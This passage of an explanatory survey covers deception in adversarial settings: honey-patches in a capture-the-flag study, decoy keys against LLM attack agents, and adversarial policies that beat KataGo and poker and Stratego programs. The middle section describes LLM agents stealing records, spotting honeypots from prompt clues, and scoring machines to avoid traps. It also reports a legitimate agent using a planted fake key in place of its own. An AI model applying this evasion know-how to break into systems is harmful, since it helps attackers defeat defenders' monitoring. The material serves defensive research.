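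In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) ran a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants break into programs to steal a hidden piece of text called a flag. The contest had 18 sessions and three vulnerable programs, each with either no defence, a filter that blocks known attacks, or a honey-patch. A honey-patch repairs the flaw and diverts the attacker to a copy of the program with a fake flag.

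| Program | Real flag taken, no defence | Real flag taken, filter | Fake flag taken, honey-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Harder | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Hardest | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

No participant took a real flag from a honey-patched program, and those who took fake ones didn't notice until the researchers told them. After being told, one participant escaped from the decoy. Like France in the hypergame, these attackers had no reason to expect the move that defeated them, and the contest ended before they could learn from it.

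Bhambri and colleagues used the results to correct a Markov game, a model in which play moves between stages with probabilities that depend on both sides' choices. An expert had guessed that each trap would catch 40% of attackers. Replacing this and other guesses with measured rates somewhat lowered the defender's expected payoff early in the game but hardly changed the recommended strategy. When later payoffs counted almost as much as immediate ones, the recommended probability of starting by honey-patching the easiest program rose from 46% to 50%.

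The paper concludes that deception outperforms ordinary patching and blocking, but the contest did not include an ordinary patch for comparison. An ordinary patch that worked would also have protected every real flag. The deception's added benefit was that 12 of the 18 attackers who encountered a honey-patch left believing they had succeeded, while the defender could watch what they did.

### AI agents and the position of the bait

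According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source framework for attacks by teams of AI agents, within two months of its release in July 2026.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) made the comparison that the capture-the-flag study lacked. The target was an isolated, artificial records service that leaked a real access key on a page meant for programmers. In an initial trial, the service also had decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the attacker, a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored every decoy, read the real key and exported the records in six requests.

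An attacker with a working route has no reason to explore, so bait works better at a bottleneck, as in Durkota and colleagues' attack graphs. Ghifiardi therefore replaced the real key with a fake one. An attacker that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, then attacked each version of the service 20 times.

| Defence | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service cut it off |
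|---|---|---|
| Real key still exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key accounted for the entire reduction in stolen records, and deception added nothing to it. The fake key did identify the attacker almost every time, which matters if the attacker has another way in. In a separate test, the attacker held a valid key but also logged in to a decoy. The service refused the attacker's next request for the records about 0.3 seconds after the decoy login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

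The agents knew from their instructions where to look, so the 60 sessions don't show whether they would have found the bait on their own. Each session began with a new conversation, so no agent could learn from an earlier session that the key was a trap. Twenty sessions without a theft are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* points out a related weakness in two other recent defences, AgentSnare and AgentTrap. Both try to keep an AI attacker busy with fake material but leave the real route open, so they protect the target only while the agent prefers the bait. The paper proposes sending every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, so that even a successful attack does not harm the original.

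### Clues, recognition and stronger models

The vague warning at Tularosa made people suspicious without helping them recognise decoys. More specific advice did help at least one AI agent, the deception-aware attacker presented in *Rouxii* (2026). According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), this agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues for detecting them, compared with 19% without those clues.

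To protect 20 real servers in the first honeypot example, the defender needed 40 honeypots that the attacker couldn't recognise. If these rates applied to that example and the agent never mistook a real server for a honeypot, the defender would need about 50 honeypots against the agent without clues and more than 1,300 against the agent with clues. Adding the clues would take the attacker very little effort, since they are only a few more lines of text. Custom-built honeypots might be harder to recognise than open-source ones, which anyone can study in advance.

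*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The honeypot models, however, assume that an attacker avoids any decoy it has identified. If the agent with clues avoided only half of the honeypots it recognised, about 80 honeypots would be enough in the same example.

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, give the agent a rule for acting on its suspicions. Their agent has a limited budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and faces 20 machines, of which 8 are honeypots. It first rejects the most suspicious machines and then gives each of the others a score:

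bV − (1 − b)P.

Here b is how genuine the machine looks and V is how serious its vulnerability is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.438. An attacker can use essentially this calculation to decide whether honeypots should deter it. If V is 0.9 and the agent can't tell the machines apart, honeypots would have to make up more than 67% of the network to deter it, compared with 40% here.

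Xie and colleagues report that this approach lets agents use their budget effectively. Their detector learned from other honeypots, possibly of the same families, so this agent comes closer than the others to a planner trained on past deceptions. However, the defender in the experiment doesn't change its honeypots in response to the agent.

A defender who knew this rule could exploit it. The agent subtracts points for tokens it has already used on a machine, and subtracts more when it is using up its budget too quickly. Past token use may be a reasonable sign that a machine is difficult, but a rational planner would weigh the tokens still needed against the possible gain. The defender could make the first steps on its real machines take more time and tokens, and the agent might then leave when it was close to success.

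It isn't clear whether stronger models are harder to deceive. Ghifiardi also let teams of five agents attack the service with the fake key. The service cut off four of the five agents when the 4-billion-parameter model ran them, and three of the five when the 9.7-billion-parameter model did. Each model had only one trial, and in the second trial the agents would have failed anyway because they kept requesting the records from an address that didn't exist. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which might be better at spotting bait or finding a way around it.

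### When a legitimate program takes the bait

Ghifiardi also found that legitimate programs sometimes use decoys. In the trial with the smaller model, a sixth agent had legitimate work to do and the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the page with the fake key, used that key instead of its own, and lost access. In the trial with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but didn't use it.

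Even a low rate of such mistakes could make a decoy much less reliable as an alarm. Suppose one client in a hundred is an attacker, and 95% of attackers take the bait, but so do 1% of legitimate AI clients. Bayes' rule then gives a 49% chance that a client that takes the bait is an attacker, compared with 100% if legitimate clients never took it. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways the defender can reverse, such as the 15-minute block.

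## Go, poker and Stratego programs against opponents built to beat them

The AI agents in the decoy experiments were fairly weak planners, but the best programs for Go, poker and Stratego beat human champions. In theory, a player that follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game gets at least its security value on average, however its opponent bluffs.

### From the theorem to a program

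The promise applies to exact equilibrium strategies, but nobody can compute one for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Real programs only approximate one. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent can get by playing the best possible reply to it than the opponent would get in equilibrium. In the guarding game, if the defender guards A 60% of the time instead of two thirds, an attacker who always hits A averages 0.8 instead of 0.67, so the defender's exploitability is 0.13.

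Researchers can sometimes calculate exactly how well a program would do against an opponent built to beat it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did so for five fairly large games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Over 7,000 training runs, specialised game-theoretic methods did no better than general-purpose ones.

In the largest games, even the best reply to a program is too hard to compute. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. For bigger games, researchers train an opponent to beat the program and measure how much it wins. This is only a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more, but how much training the opponent needs also indicates how hard the weakness is to find.

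### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights, and they assumed that KataGo wouldn't change. This let them model KataGo's planning very well. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when looking ahead.

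The first version learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

The second version lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. If the players alternate colours, perfect play guarantees at least half the games on average, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

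KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Both players see the whole board, so the overestimate came from KataGo's own evaluation of the position, not from hidden information. Chess players once exploited early computers in a similar way, offering them moves that looked good only as far ahead as the machine could search. A perfect Go player wouldn't need to randomise, so it could publish its source code without risk, but predictability was a weakness for KataGo because it also made mistakes.

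Predicting KataGo's moves accurately helped the attacker a lot. Against KataGo with eight search steps per move, the passing trick won 88% of games when the attacker simulated KataGo exactly, but 15% when it assumed that KataGo wasn't searching. The program that captured rings also lost to human amateurs, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

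The idea behind the trick transferred better than the program did. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. For one, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the old design caused the weakness.

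| Defence | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
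| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the institute FAR.AI on the same research.) In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing.

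The attacks still required fairly little computing. The gift attacker used 6% as much as its victim's training, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. More search helped KataGo a great deal against some of them, but not reliably.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. The attacker had the advantage of going last and practising on a copy of the finished program. A planner kept secret and updated often would be a harder target, although the human expert's success shows that an attacker can sometimes practise on one program and beat another.

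KataGo's first official release with transformer networks came out in July 2026. The new networks are stronger, but the vision transformer's losses suggest that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself.

Two events that summer show how useful the trick may still be. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he opened in a way that left KataGo less room for a comeback and then defended his lead.

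A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, said people can now beat the best programs by playing messy moves that look stupid. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said this works even after giving the program nine stones. If he's right, the trick far more than makes up for the difference in skill between the best human and KataGo.

### Poker programs that lost more than folding

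Poker hides information, so a good program has to bluff and allow for bluffs. Early programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, were far from equilibrium. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested programs with *local best response*, which uses a program's betting probabilities to search for profitable replies. Programs that treated similar hands as identical lost over 3 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). They included the second- and third-best programs in that year's main computer competition.

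A player who folds every hand loses an average of only 0.75 big blinds per hand, by alternating between forced bets of 1 and 0.5. So these programs could beat most rivals and still be much more exploitable than that player. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes this to the way they translated bets. Each program had solved a simplified game with a few bet sizes, and had to treat any other bet as one of those. An opponent could profit from the difference between the actual bet and the one the program substituted, while hiding only its cards.

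*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that did much better, winning over 0.35 big blinds per hand against the same test. This doesn't prove that the program has low exploitability, because the test assumes nobody will bet again during the hand, and a more sophisticated opponent might find a weakness it missed.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepMind's program DeepNash, which aimed at an approximate equilibrium and reached the level of human experts. At the 2023 world championship, however, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

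*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for Ataraxos, which won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with at least $3 million for DeepNash.

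Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and it uses others that people consider too risky. It surrounds its flag with bombs about two thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of bombs can't be sure what is behind it. Players also found its pieces hard to identify from their movements.

In a shorter version of the game with eight pieces, Niemeijer played 50 games against Ataraxos without search, losing 26 and winning 21. He then played 50 against the full program, which was stronger but arranged its pieces in the same way. Despite his practice, he did worse, losing 31 and winning 14.

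*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in a real-time strategy game that hides part of the map. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the paper's program beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

These results show that bluffing by expert humans isn't enough to beat the programs, but they don't give an upper bound on exploitability. KataGo was also far better than any professional, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses in the three years before their attack. A person playing 20 games is a much weaker test than a program that can practise against a copy of its opponent. The code for Ataraxos is public, so somebody could run the stronger test.

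### Safe play and tuned play

An equilibrium strategy protects a player but doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. A strategy tuned to that opponent can win more, but *StratFormer* (2026) points out that it can also become highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent.

A simplified poker hand shows how this helps a deceiver. There is 1 chip in the pot, and the bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The bettor can bet 1 chip or check. After a check, both players show their cards. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or pay 1 chip to see the cards. In equilibrium, the bettor bets all of its winning hands and half of its losing hands, and the caller calls half of all bets.

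| Caller's average winnings | Calls half of all bets | Always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bettor bluffs with half its losing hands | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bettor bluffs with all its losing hands | 0.25 | 0 |

Against a caller who calls half the time, the bettor can stop bluffing indefinitely at no cost. If the caller studies the record and starts folding to every bet, the caller's winnings double. The bettor can then bluff every time, and the caller wins nothing. A caller who folds never sees the bettor's cards, so its only warning is that the bettor now bets every hand instead of half of them.

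*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns of this kind of trap. As in the attacks on learning planners, the deceiver loses only if it keeps pretending after the planner has responded. Here the loss is 0.25 per hand.

The caller can compromise by limiting how far it departs from equilibrium. If it calls 40% of bets, it can gain or lose at most 0.05 relative to equilibrium. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes another method, which assumes that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays the best reply to the caller's strategy. In this game, the caller would always fold if p is above one half and play the equilibrium strategy if p is below one half.

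More cautious methods exploit an opponent only while still guaranteeing the value of the game, but they usually need an exact equilibrium strategy. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends them to approximate strategies by guaranteeing only that the program does no worse than its own strategy's worst case. For the weaker poker programs of 2016, this guarantee would have been weak, because it would have allowed losses of more than 3 big blinds per hand.

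*AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, including some it didn't meet in training. Playing against an opponent that only pretends to be weak would be a different test.

Ataraxos doesn't learn from its opponent. Its guesses about hidden pieces come from its own practice games, so Niemeijer couldn't mislead it by building up a false pattern. But it can still fit its play too closely to a simulated opponent. Before each move, it searches by simulating how the game might continue, with its own network playing both sides, and a penalty keeps its choice close to what the network would normally do. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. It had found moves that exploited the simulated opponent's quirks but failed against other opponents.

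### Where the guarantee stops

Military planning often involves more than two parties, and then an equilibrium strategy may guarantee nothing. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. When all three toss coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree to always match, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, although it is still playing its equilibrium strategy.

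The guarantee can also fail when the players' interests aren't wholly opposed. In the guarding game where the attacker values both targets at 1 but the defender loses 2 at A and 1 at B, the equilibrium defender guards A half the time and expects to lose 2/3. If the attacker always goes to A, it earns the same as before, but the defender's average loss rises to 1. The defender could have limited its average loss to 2/3, whatever the attacker does, by guarding A two thirds of the time. In a game like this, the defender has to choose between its equilibrium strategy and its security strategy, which are the same in a zero-sum game.

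Finally, these programs learn by playing enormous numbers of games under known rules. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Small inaccuracies may not matter. Ataraxos played Niemeijer under a rule that declared a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but it had trained with a limit of 100 moves, which worked better than training with the real limit. A missing move is more serious. If a war simulator had left out an attack through the Ardennes, as France's table did, a program could have played 163 million practice games, the same number as Ataraxos, without learning to defend against that attack.
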